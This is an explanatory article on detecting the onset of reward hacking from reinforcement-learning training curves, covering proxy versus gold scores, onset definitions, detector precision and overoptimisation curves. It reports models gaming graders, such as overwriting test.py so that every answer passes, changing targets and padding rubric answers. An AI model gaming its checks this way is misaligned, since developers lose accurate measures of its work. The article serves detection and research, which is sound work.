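# Detecting the Onset of Proxy Exploitation from Training Curves

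## What is proxy exploitation, and when does it begin?

Proxy exploitation, more widely known as reward hacking, is behaviour that earns an AI model a high score in training without accomplishing the task the score is meant to reflect. It occurs in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the attempts that an automatic grader scores highly. Developers use this method to make language models better at programming, mathematics and open-ended conversation, but the grader nearly always measures something simpler than what they want. For example, a test suite runs a program on a few dozen inputs, although users will run it on others.

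Exploitation can be absent at the start of a training run and common by the end. A developer who knew the step at which it began could stop there, repair the grader, or return to an earlier copy of the model, so developers watch training curves, which plot reward, response length and similar quantities against the training step. To find the onset of exploitation, they first need to define it, and the definitions in use give different steps for the same run.

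### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model gives each possible response to a prompt some probability. In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model a policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing what to do. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic loop. In each step, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, a grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the well-scored responses more likely. Each sampled response is called a rollout. The next step samples new responses from the updated policy, and a run may continue for hundreds or thousands of steps. From time to time, the developers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, which they can test later or return to if the run goes wrong.

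The grader may be a program, such as a test suite that runs the model's code. It may also be a judge, meaning a second language model that grades responses, or a reward model trained to predict human preferences.

How strongly one rollout moves the policy depends on its advantage, a number that measures how much better the rollout did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method as a way to avoid training another large model just to estimate the baseline. The calculation is short:

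advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of its group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a policy makes 16 attempts at a hard programming problem. Fifteen fail and earn 0, and one earns 1 by tampering with the tests. The group's mean is 1/16 and its standard deviation is about 0.24, so the tampering rollout has an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure has about −0.26. The update therefore strongly reinforces tampering. If four of the other attempts had solved the problem honestly, all five successful attempts would have had the same advantage, about +1.5, because the formula doesn't distinguish honest successes from dishonest ones. If all 16 had earned the same reward, the prompt would not have pushed the policy in any direction. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, notes that how informative the comparison is depends on the size of the group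 and the diversity of its rewards.

The original GRPO also limits how far the policy moves from the starting model by penalising KL divergence, a measure of how much their response probabilities differ. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports that, in experiments with this kind of training, removing the penalty raised reward and moved the model farther from the way people answer. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models now switch the penalty off.

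### Proxy reward, gold score and held-out score

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. Developers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in ordinary circumstances. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a few self-driving cars meant to ease traffic for everyone on the road. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together among human drivers. The paper formally defines a proxy as a reward function that correlates positively with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Training then leads the policy to behave in ways the base policy seldom or never did, and the correlation can break there.

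A gold score is a more trustworthy measure of the same task, which training does not maximise. For most real tasks a gold score is difficult or impossible to obtain, so researchers build small environments where it is easy to compute. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds such an environment from an arithmetic game. The model receives some numbers and a target, and must write an expression that reaches the target using each number once. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, it could write 3 × 5 + 7. The problem is in one file, solution.py, and a second file, test.py, checks the answer. The model can rewrite both.

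An honest rollout fills in the expression, while an exploiting one can replace the check in test.py with a line that always returns True, so that any expression passes. The proxy reward is 1 if the submitted test.py returns True. The gold score, which training never uses, is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. A rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a gold score of 0 is a hack. One 7-billion-parameter model, first trained on worked examples, about 1% of which cheated, ended up hacking 96% of problems, almost always by overwriting the check. A smaller model without this preparation left the check alone but, on about 60% of problems, changed the target to a number it could reach.

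A held-out score, which measures performance on tasks that developers keep out of training, is easy to mistake for a gold score. Khalifa and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems for validation. If the model's own test.py graded those problems, a model that overwrites tests would pass nearly all of them, because overwriting works equally well on new problems. Held-out tasks guard against memorisation, but catching exploitation also requires a grader that the policy cannot tamper with. *Right in the Right Way* provides one on the same exercise by running the model's solution against a trusted copy of test.py.

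A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may simply contain a bug rather than exploit the tests, and Khalifa and colleagues don't call it a hack on that evidence alone. When they evaluated their models on ordinary coding benchmarks, they used another language model to look for answers copied from the visible tests. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models against an incomplete test suite and used score thresholds to identify hacks. Among solutions that score at least 0.8 on the proxy, they call a solution a hack if its gold score is below 0.1 and "narrow-honest" if it is between 0.1 and 0.8.

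*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses a broader definition of a hack. In one of its environments, a correct program still counts as a hack if the model also wrote a rigged test function, because the code shows the attempt whether or not the model needed it. The exploit share, the fraction of rollouts at a training step that exploit the proxy, therefore depends on the labelling rule as well as on the model.

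### Plateau and decline

While the proxy reward keeps climbing, the gold score can either level off or fall. People use the same terms for both, although only a fall means the policy has become worse at the task. Suppose a policy solves 50 problems out of 100. If it learns to rig the tests on the 50 it cannot solve, the proxy reward doubles and the gold score stays the same. The extra optimisation doesn't help with the task, but the policy can still solve everything it could before. If it then starts to rig the tests on problems it used to solve, each further step lowers the gold score.

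Khalifa and colleagues observed both patterns. Some models reached a plateau in true performance and then began exploiting the proxy, while others stopped producing correct solutions that they had produced earlier. For a developer, a plateau mostly means wasted computing time, though the model may also now give a rigged answer where it would once have failed openly. If true performance has declined, the best checkpoint is an earlier one.

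In the broad sense, overoptimisation means training past the point where more proxy reward brings more true quality, whether true quality then plateaus or declines. Some authors use the term only for the decline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, describes it as the true objective getting better and then worse. Formal definitions of reward hacking differ in the same way. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and noise. It defines hacking as the bias part rising while the true part is flat or falling, so a plateau is enough. An older definition by Skalse and colleagues requires that optimising the proxy strictly decrease true performance, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang,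 Tian and colleagues, 2026).

Laidlaw and colleagues use an even stricter definition, under which hacking has occurred only when the true reward ends up below that of the base policy. They argue that a definition needs some threshold, since mediocre results are not as clear a failure of training as nonsense is. The base policy is a natural threshold because a developer whose model ends up worse than it started would have done better not to train at all. However, this definition identifies hacking late, because a model can lose most of what it gained in true reward before it falls below the base policy.

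### Three dates for one run

The figures below are invented. They describe a coding run that the developers evaluate every 100 steps, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Step | Proxy reward | Gold score | Gap | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 1% |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 5% |
| 300 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 38% |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 66% |

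One definition places the onset where the gap between the proxy and gold scores passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, that is step 200. A developer who cares about harm would place it at step 400, when the gold score first falls. Deng and colleagues place it at the first step where at least half of the rollouts exploit the proxy, which is step 500. At step 200 the model is still improving quickly at the task while it learns to exploit the proxy, but by step 500 it is worse at the task than it was at step 100. If the starting model had a gold score of 0.35, step 500 is also the first point at which Laidlaw and colleagues would call the behavior hacking.

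The gap gives the earliest onset and is the most sensitive to choices that nobody can fully justify. Raising the threshold to 0.10 moves the onset to step 300. Ordinary bugs that the proxy's tests miss also widen the gap, and if the gold tests are harder, a gap exists before training begins. Sampling noise can also produce a gap. With 256 rollouts at a step, the default of Deng and colleagues, a pass rate near 0.5 has a standard error of at least 0.03. If the developers measure proxy and gold on separate sets of rollouts, the gap has a standard error of about 0.044, and a clean run will cross the 0.05 threshold by chance at roughly one evaluation in eight. Scoring the same rollouts with both graders removes most of this noise. Wang, Hao and colleagues also smooth their curves, require the exploit itself to be common among high-scoring outputs, and report an interval of steps instead of a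 single step.

The fall of the gold score has a different weakness, which is that a peak can be identified only after the score has dropped. The 0.50 at step 300 looks like progress until the score falls to 0.44, and a careful developer will want another reading to confirm that the drop is real. The half-of-rollouts rule is barely affected by noise, but it requires a label for every rollout, and in this run it doesn't mark the onset until the gold score has lost two fifths of its peak value.

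These differences affect lead time, the number of steps or checkpoints between an alarm and the harm it warns of. Researchers often use lead time to advertise a detector. If a detector raises its alarm at step 300 of the invented run, it is 200 steps early when onset means half of rollouts, 100 steps early when onset means a falling gold score, and 100 steps late when onset means a gap of 0.05.

The coding experiments of Beigi and colleagues show the same spread in real data. The gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and later collapsed to 0.12, while the proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86. They define onset as the first checkpoint at which hacks make up at least 25% of rollouts in two consecutive evaluations, which occurred near step 164. Hacks made up about 40% of rollouts at step 180, so a 50% threshold would have put onset later still. Their warning signal, which is based on the model's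 answers to questions about proposed solutions, crossed its threshold near step 124. They report a lead of about 40 steps, but the signal came about 24 steps after the gold pass rate peaked. After that peak, the policy first moved from programs that pass both test suites to narrow-honest ones, and outright hacks took over only later. The 40-step lead therefore depends on whether the definition of exploitation includes that earlier drift.

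### Measuring a detector's mistakes

Lead time doesn't measure how often a detector is wrong, so researchers also compare its flags with the true labels. For example, if 20 of 100 rollouts exploit the proxy and the other 80 are clean, a detector might flag 24 rollouts, 16 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of exploiting rollouts that it flags, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged rollouts that exploit the proxy, is 16 out of 24, or 67%. Its false-positive rate, the share of clean rollouts that it flags, is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

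A detector's precision can change greatly during a run even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same, because precision also depends on how common exploitation is. At step 100 of the invented run, 10 of 1,000 rollouts exploit the proxy. This detector catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 99 clean rollouts, so only about 7% of its flags are right. At step 500, 660 of 1,000 rollouts exploit the proxy. The detector catches 528 of them and wrongly flags 34 clean rollouts, so its precision is 94%. A flag on a single rollout is therefore weak evidence early in a run, when a warning would be most useful.

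A detector may give a verdict on each rollout, each checkpoint or each whole run, and a 10% false-positive rate means something different in each case. If a monitor tests every checkpoint and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each clean one, a clean run with five checkpoints has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm. With 20 checkpoints, the chance is 88%.

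## What does it show when training reward rises and an independent score does not?

The most direct way to look for exploitation is to plot the proxy reward and a gold score over training and see where they diverge. In the best-known pattern, both rise at first, then the gold score falls while the proxy keeps rising. Such a fall, if well measured, is good evidence that the policy is getting worse at the task. A gap without a fall is much weaker evidence, because memorisation, a change of tasks or even a difference in units can produce a gap.

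### The peaked curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave this pattern its standard mathematical form. Collecting human ratings at every point of a curve is too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the gold standard. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the results. Finally, they optimised a policy against each small model and scored the policy's responses with the large one.

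They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy's weights alone: it draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one that the proxy scores highest, so a larger n means stronger optimisation. In both cases they measured the distance from the initial policy by KL divergence. With d for the square root of that divergence, the gold scores fitted these formulas:

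reinforcement learning: gold = d(α − β log d)

best-of-n sampling: gold = d(α − βd)

The initial policy scores 0 on this scale, and log is the natural logarithm. The coefficient α describes the early gain per unit of distance, and β describes how quickly the gain shrinks. Researchers must estimate both from measured gold scores.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β).

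For example, in reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4. It returns to zero when log d = α/β, at d = 7.39 or a KL divergence of 54.6, and the policy is then no better than before training. The gold score stays within 10% of its peak between KL divergences of 4 and 16, so a developer would see a long, nearly level stretch rather than a sharp peak.

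Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't hold near the start of training. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which means the gold score peaks later and higher. More preference data also helped, but no equally clean formula describes its effect, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still lists this as an open problem.

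Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found the same shape using openly available models. They mislabelled 25% of the preference data because human raters disagree at roughly that rate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

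In the original experiments, though, the "gold" score is only the score from a larger model. On one test prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold model gave 0.48 to the correct answer, "A sponge", and 0.55 to a sentence about potholes.

### Why the gold score falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the gold score plus independent noise. Optimising it selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings this much gold score:

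variance of gold ÷ (variance of gold + variance of noise)

With equal variances, that is half a point. The gap between the curves then widens for as long as training continues, even though the gold score keeps rising.

The gold score falls only if the proxy becomes misleading for the kinds of outputs that training pushes the policy toward. For example, if longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The policy then learns to write answers longer than any in that data, at lengths where more words no longer help. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to failures of this sort.

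Pass-or-fail graders such as test suites need a slightly different analysis, because their random errors attach to no feature that a policy could learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the expected proxy score as follows:

proxy = a + (1 − a − b) × gold

Here, a is the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts, and b is the share of correct responses that it rejects. With a = 0.1 and b = 0, the proxy score is 0.37 when the gold score is 0.30, and 0.64 when the gold score is 0.60, so the gap between them shrinks as the policy improves. If the gap grows instead, either the grader's error rates have changed or the policy now produces responses on which the grader errs more often.

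In the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed, random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors the policy could learn to trigger led to plateaus or collapse. In one controlled arithmetic experiment, researchers rigged the checker to accept wrong answers that contained a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", true accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the initial policy produced the trigger and how much advantage the trigger gave.

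Some gaps are harmless. In another study in the survey, researchers trained a policy on unit tests that some wrong programs could pass. This inflated training reward by 8.37 points but left held-out accuracy essentially unchanged.

### Curves from rubric-based training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for the peaked curve in a setting closer to current practice. They used GRPO to train openly available Qwen3 models on medical rubrics and, in separate runs, on science rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

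Every 20 steps, the policy also answered prompts from a different benchmark. The training judge and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded these answers. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so it was practical for periodic checks but not for training. The medical benchmark had 1,000 prompts, and the science benchmark had 368 that did not appear in the training data.

With the 8-billion-parameter model, the medical gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. On the science pair, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. Smaller models showed the same pattern.

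| Benchmark and model size | Gold peak | Mean gold, steps 400–600 | Mean gap between judges, same steps | Mean training reward, same steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points | 98.0% |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 46.9 points | 96.9% |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.0 points | 97.2% |
| Science, 8B | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points | 94.8% |
| Science, 4B | 63.2% | 41.6% | 46.6 points | 96.2% |
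| Science, 1.7B | 50.3% | 34.4% | 48.1 points | 92.7% |

Yang and colleagues base their argument on the direction of the curves and do not interpret the size of the gap. A constant error in the gold judge's scores would shift the gold curve up or down, but it couldn't make the curve fall while the proxy rises. Errors that change as the policy changes could, and they concede that the curves can't rule this out.

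They therefore also compared the judges criterion by criterion at step 600. On the medical benchmark, the training judge accepted 41.5% of criteria that the gold judge rejected, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%. The late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, as one would expect from a policy that had learned to satisfy generic criteria.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, constructed the gold score more carefully. They used three strong judges from different companies and counted a training judge's credit as incorrect only if all three rejected it. They also measured what fraction of the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, was incorrect. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that fraction rose during training from 39% to 65%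 on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Even that panel can miss exploitation, because it grades with the same rubrics as the training judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare responses without a rubric, the judges preferred the model from before training, including in the run with the stronger training judge. Responses had become more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. A gold score that shares the proxy's flaw can keep rising during this kind of exploitation.

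### A flawed proxy need not produce a peak

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out when the peaked curve should appear. Their theorem covers best-of-n sampling and similar ways of choosing among sampled responses, but not reinforcement learning in general.

If we rank every response that the initial policy might give by its proxy score, the highest-scoring of n samples has a 5% chance of coming from the top 5% when n = 1, a 40% chance when n = 10, and an over 99% chance when n = 100. The effect of optimisation therefore depends on how quality varies across the whole ranking when n is small, but almost entirely on quality at the very top when n is large. If the proxy is sound except among its highest-scoring responses, more optimisation helps until most of the chosen responses come from that group.

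Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four regimes by how true quality changes at the two ends of the ranking.

| True quality at the bottom of the proxy ranking | True quality at the top | Effect of stronger optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with proxy score | Rises with proxy score | Quality keeps improving |
| Rises | Falls | Quality improves, then declines ("reward hacking") |
| Falls | Rises | Quality declines, then improves ("reward grokking") |
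| Falls | Falls | Quality declines from the start |

Expected quality can change direction more than once as n grows if true quality does so along the proxy ranking. Their claim that the theorem rules this out for any bounded true reward is therefore too broad. For example, suppose a response at position u in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, has a true quality of u³ − u³⁰ + u³⁰⁰. Expected quality is then 0.55 at n = 12, 0.45 at n = 80 and 0.80 at n = 1,000. The four regimes hold when true quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. Otherwise, a developer who sees the gold score fall can't be sure that it will keep falling.

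The effect of a proxy's error depends on which outputs it overrates as well as on the size of the error. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculates an example with five possible outputs whose true quality averages 0.31 at the start. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n sampling first raises true quality to 0.68 and then lowers it toward 0.10 as n increases. If the proxy instead overrates a worthless output that already makes up half of all responses, true quality declines from the start. A developer who waits for the gold score to peak would therefore miss this second kind of exploitation.

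A proxy can also score every response wrongly without doing harm. Wahi gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. It ranks all responses correctly, so selecting by it gives the same result as selecting by true quality. The constant has no effect in GRPO either, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If the proxy were twice the true reward, the gap would widen with every real improvement, but training would still be unaffected because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The size of a gap means little unless both graders use the same scale and the developer knows how far apart they were at the start.

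### Innocent causes of a gap

Developers often compare training reward with a score on a held-out benchmark. This changes both the tasks and the grader, and either change can cause a gap between the two scores. To tell which one did, developers also need to score the training tasks with the gold grader and the benchmark tasks with the training grader. The invented figures below are all for runs in which training reward has reached 90% and the gold score on the benchmark has stalled at 50%.

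| Main cause of the gap | Gold score on training tasks | Gold score on fresh tasks of the same kind | Proxy score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation of the grader | 52% | 50% | 88% |
| Memorised training tasks | 88% | 50% | 52% |
| Different task mix | 88% | 86% | 52% |

A policy that has memorised its training tasks does solve them, so a trustworthy grader also gives it high scores on those tasks. Its score drops only on new tasks. Gao and colleagues note that such overfitting is also a case of a measure failing once it becomes a target, because the training tasks are a proxy for all tasks. But it needs a different remedy, since more varied tasks help against memorisation and a better grader does not.

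If the benchmark contains different or harder problems than training does, the policy also does well on new tasks like those in training, and the gap between training reward and benchmark score usually exists from the first evaluation. Exploitation causes the training grader and the gold grader to score the same responses differently. Some exploits work only on particular training tasks, for example by copying answers from their visible tests, and these show up only when the gold grader scores the training tasks.

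The medical run of Yang and colleagues shows how much of a gap can arise without exploitation. Between steps 400 and 600, training reward averaged 98.0% and the gold score on the benchmark averaged 28.2%, a difference of almost 70 points. The training judge's own scores were about 30 points lower on the benchmark than on the training prompts, so that part of the difference reflects the change of prompts and rubrics. The other 40 points are the difference between the two judges' scores on the benchmark. That difference grew from 29 points to as much as 44 over the run, so a large part of it was a constant difference in strictness, and only the growth might reflect exploitation.

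A capability ceiling is harder to rule out. The gold score may level off because the model has learned all it can, whatever the grader. That would explain a flat gold score, but not why the proxy score, computed on the same responses, keeps rising. One way to test for a ceiling is to see whether a better grader takes the policy further. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model twice, changing only the training judge, and tested both runs on an external medical benchmark. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the last checkpoint and reached 0.316, so the weak run had not reached the model's limit.

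The gold grader may also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of sampled programs that a larger test suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so a developer who trusted the larger suite would have overstated the proxy's error by about a factor of two. Reading a few dozen responses on which the graders disagree is slow, but it is the only one of these checks that doesn't rely on another automatic score.

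### How small a decline can developers see?

Held-out scores are noisy because they rest on a limited number of questions. If a policy answers 30% of questions correctly, the standard error of its score on 150 questions is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 150), or 3.7 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two checkpoints, tested on separate sets of 150 questions, is 5.3 points. A true decline of three points would usually be too small to distinguish from this noise. A developer would need about 1,900 questions at each checkpoint for that decline to be twice the standard error.

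Looking for a peak makes matters worse, since the highest of many noisy readings is nearly always too high. Suppose a policy's true score stays at 30% throughout a run, and developers evaluate it 30 times with 150 new questions each time. The best reading will be close to 38% on average, and the later readings will look like a decline. Yang and colleagues average several evaluations from steps 400 to 600, which helps, but comparing such an average with a single best reading still exaggerates the fall.

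Using the same questions at every checkpoint removes much of the noise, because only the questions whose result changes affect the comparison. If 10 of 150 questions go from right to wrong and 4 go from wrong to right, the score drops by 4 points with a standard error of about 2.5 points. That standard error is much smaller than 5.3, but the drop is still not a clear result. Drawing several responses to each question reduces the noise further.

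By this standard, the declines that Yang and colleagues report on the science benchmark are clear. With 368 prompts, the standard error of one evaluation is at most 2.6 points, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600. The medical decline of three points rests on the average of 11 evaluations, and both smaller models declined as well, so it is more credible than a three-point drop between a single pair of evaluations, which would be doubtful.

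Larger evaluation sets don't remove differences between training runs. Yang and colleagues tested leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step, as a remedy. When they left out about half of the criteria for the 4-billion-parameter model on the medical pair, the late gold score was 26.2%, compared with 23.2% for ordinary training. A second run with the same configuration averaged 23.1%, which is no better. Nearly all their other results come from single runs. A fall in the score within one run is therefore safer evidence than a difference of a few points between two runs.

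### Why KL divergence does not locate the peak

Measuring KL divergence from the initial policy takes little compute because it requires only the two models' response probabilities and no gold grader. In the formulas of Gao and colleagues, the peak occurs at a particular value of d, so a developer might hope to stop training when the divergence reaches the corresponding value.

For a given optimisation method and reward model, the gold score peaked at a fairly stable KL divergence. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same value. But that value depends steeply on α and β, which the developer can estimate only from gold scores. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak in reinforcement learning is at a KL divergence of 7.4. It moves to 20 with β = 0.4 and to 3.8 with β = 0.6. An error of 20% in β can therefore mean stopping at about half the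 right divergence or at almost three times it.

KL divergence values also can't be compared directly across methods. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, best-of-n sampling with 12,500 samples corresponds to a KL divergence of only 8.4, while reinforcement learning runs could exceed 150. Gao and colleagues found that both the improvement and the later decline took far more divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in their reinforcement learning runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A steady rise is normal during training and is not a warning by itself.

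More fundamentally, KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not in which direction. Wahi shows this with three equally likely outputs, one of which the proxy overrates. A policy that raises a harmless output's probability to 70% has a divergence of 0.28 and produces the overrated output 15% of the time. Another policy exploits the proxy more, producing the overrated output 40% of the time, even though its divergence is only 0.013, about 20 times smaller.

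The usual measure can also miss harmful changes. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilising this kind of training, points out that this measure penalises a policy for producing responses that the reference model would rarely give, but not for abandoning good responses that the reference model does give. If the reference model uses two sound methods equally often and the policy drops one entirely, the divergence is only 0.69. The divergence from the reference model to the policy would be infinite, so *ARMOR* tracks both directions.

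Adding a KL penalty to the reward doesn't solve the problem either. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with and without the penalty, so the penalty acted much like stopping early. Coste and colleagues prevented overoptimisation of a single reward model with a penalty alone, but the penalty had to be strong enough that it noticeably lowered final performance. When they combined several reward models and rewarded only what the models agreed on, a penalty one twentieth as strong was enough and caused no notable loss in performance.

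## What does a sudden jump in reward show?

In some runs, training reward stays nearly level for hundreds of steps and then climbs most of the way to its maximum. Such a jump shows only that the policy now does much more of something that the grader rewards. Developers tend to distrust this shape because exploitation often produces it, but real learning can produce it too, as can a change that the developers made to the tasks or the grader.

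### Why exploitation looks flat and then steep

Suppose a policy can respond to a task in two ways. With probability p it exploits the grader, and otherwise it makes an honest attempt, which earns less reward on average. Call the difference D. The average reward of all rollouts already includes the exploits, so an exploiting rollout beats that average by (1 − p)D. Training strengthens the exploit in proportion to this advantage and to how often the exploit turns up, which is p. This gives a simple growth model:

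dp/dt = k·p(1 − p)

Here t is the training step, and the constant k combines D with the speed of learning. While p is small, the exploit share grows by a nearly constant percentage per step. Growth slows near the end because few honest attempts remain.

The table shows the model starting from an exploit share of 0.1%, with k = 0.02. For the last column, honest attempts pass 40% of the time and exploits always pass.

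| Step | Exploit share | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 40.1% |
| 116 | 1% | 40.6% |
| 235 | 10% | 46% |
| 345 | 50% | 70% |
| 455 | 90% | 94% |

In the first 116 steps, the share p of rollouts that exploit the proxy grows tenfold, but average reward rises by only half a percentage point, which sampling noise in a batch of 256 rollouts would hide. Those steps are a third of the time exploitation takes to reach half of rollouts. Between steps 235 and 455, average reward rises by 48 percentage points. Nothing new happens when the reward curve bends upward, because the odds of exploitation, p/(1 − p), grow by 2% per step throughout.

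### How far real runs follow the model

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a paper by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes experiments that planted exploits of known starting frequency in a small language model. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the reward secretly favoured stories that contained a particular word, with a separate experiment for each word. The predictions below come from the growth model with k = 0.23, which fits the two most common words in the table.

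| Rewarded word | Share of stories at the start | Steps to reach 50% | Predicted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 | 28 |

The rarer words also took off, but much later than predicted. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays an exploit but does not make it safe. The starting shares of the rarest words are rough estimates, since they correspond to one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories. The words also differ in how easily they fit into a story about a forest. "Copper" can describe leaves, but the model had to change the kind of story it told to include "Tuesday".

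The equation may also overstate how quickly rare behaviour grows. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects it to the natural gradient, which corrects each update for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. For ordinary gradient ascent, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that mixes several fixed behaviours. With two behaviours, its equations give growth proportional to p²(1 − p)². An exploit growing from a 0.1% share to 50% then spends about nine tenths of that time below 1%, so the curve is flatter at first and bends more sharply. GRPO has the opposite effect on early growth, because dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a rare success a very large advantage.

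An experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues supports the idea that training can change how often a model uses behaviours it already has. They taught a small model to answer half the time as "Alice", who solved questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and half the time as "Bob", who did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions. The model came to answer almost always as Alice, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, even though the two sets contained the same questions.

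Chance matters most while the exploit is rare. When the exploit share is 0.1%, a batch of 256 rollouts has only a 23% chance of containing at least one exploit. The other batches contain no exploit for training to reinforce. If luck doubles the share early in one run, the rest of that run's curve shifts 35 steps earlier in the growth model. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, the median onset in five runs differed by an average of 24% from the median in five more runs of the same recipe.

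In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated the role of sampling in ordinary mathematics training. They continued training from one checkpoint in two ways, with the same data order and settings but different random samples. Of 134 hard problems that the checkpoint had failed in all 64 attempts, one continuation solved 12 and the other about 8, averaged over three runs. The difference is modest, but it arose within a few training steps.

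The growth model also treats k as fixed, although the exploit's advantage depends on how much reward the policy can get without it. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" alongside a set of writing instructions, the word appeared in half of responses after 38 steps if the instructions were almost impossible to satisfy together, and after 77 steps if the policy could still improve at following them. A developer who makes the intended task too hard may therefore make the jump happen earlier.

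Finally, the growth model predicts that exploitation always approaches 100%, but it often doesn't. Khalifa and colleagues first trained three small models on worked examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated. One model ended at an exploit share of about 80% in every case, and the proportion of cheating examples affected only how soon it got there, as the growth model would predict. The other two levelled off at between 19% and 52%, possibly because an exploit has no advantage on tasks the policy already solves honestly. Without the worked examples, only two of the eight models they tested learned to exploit the grader.

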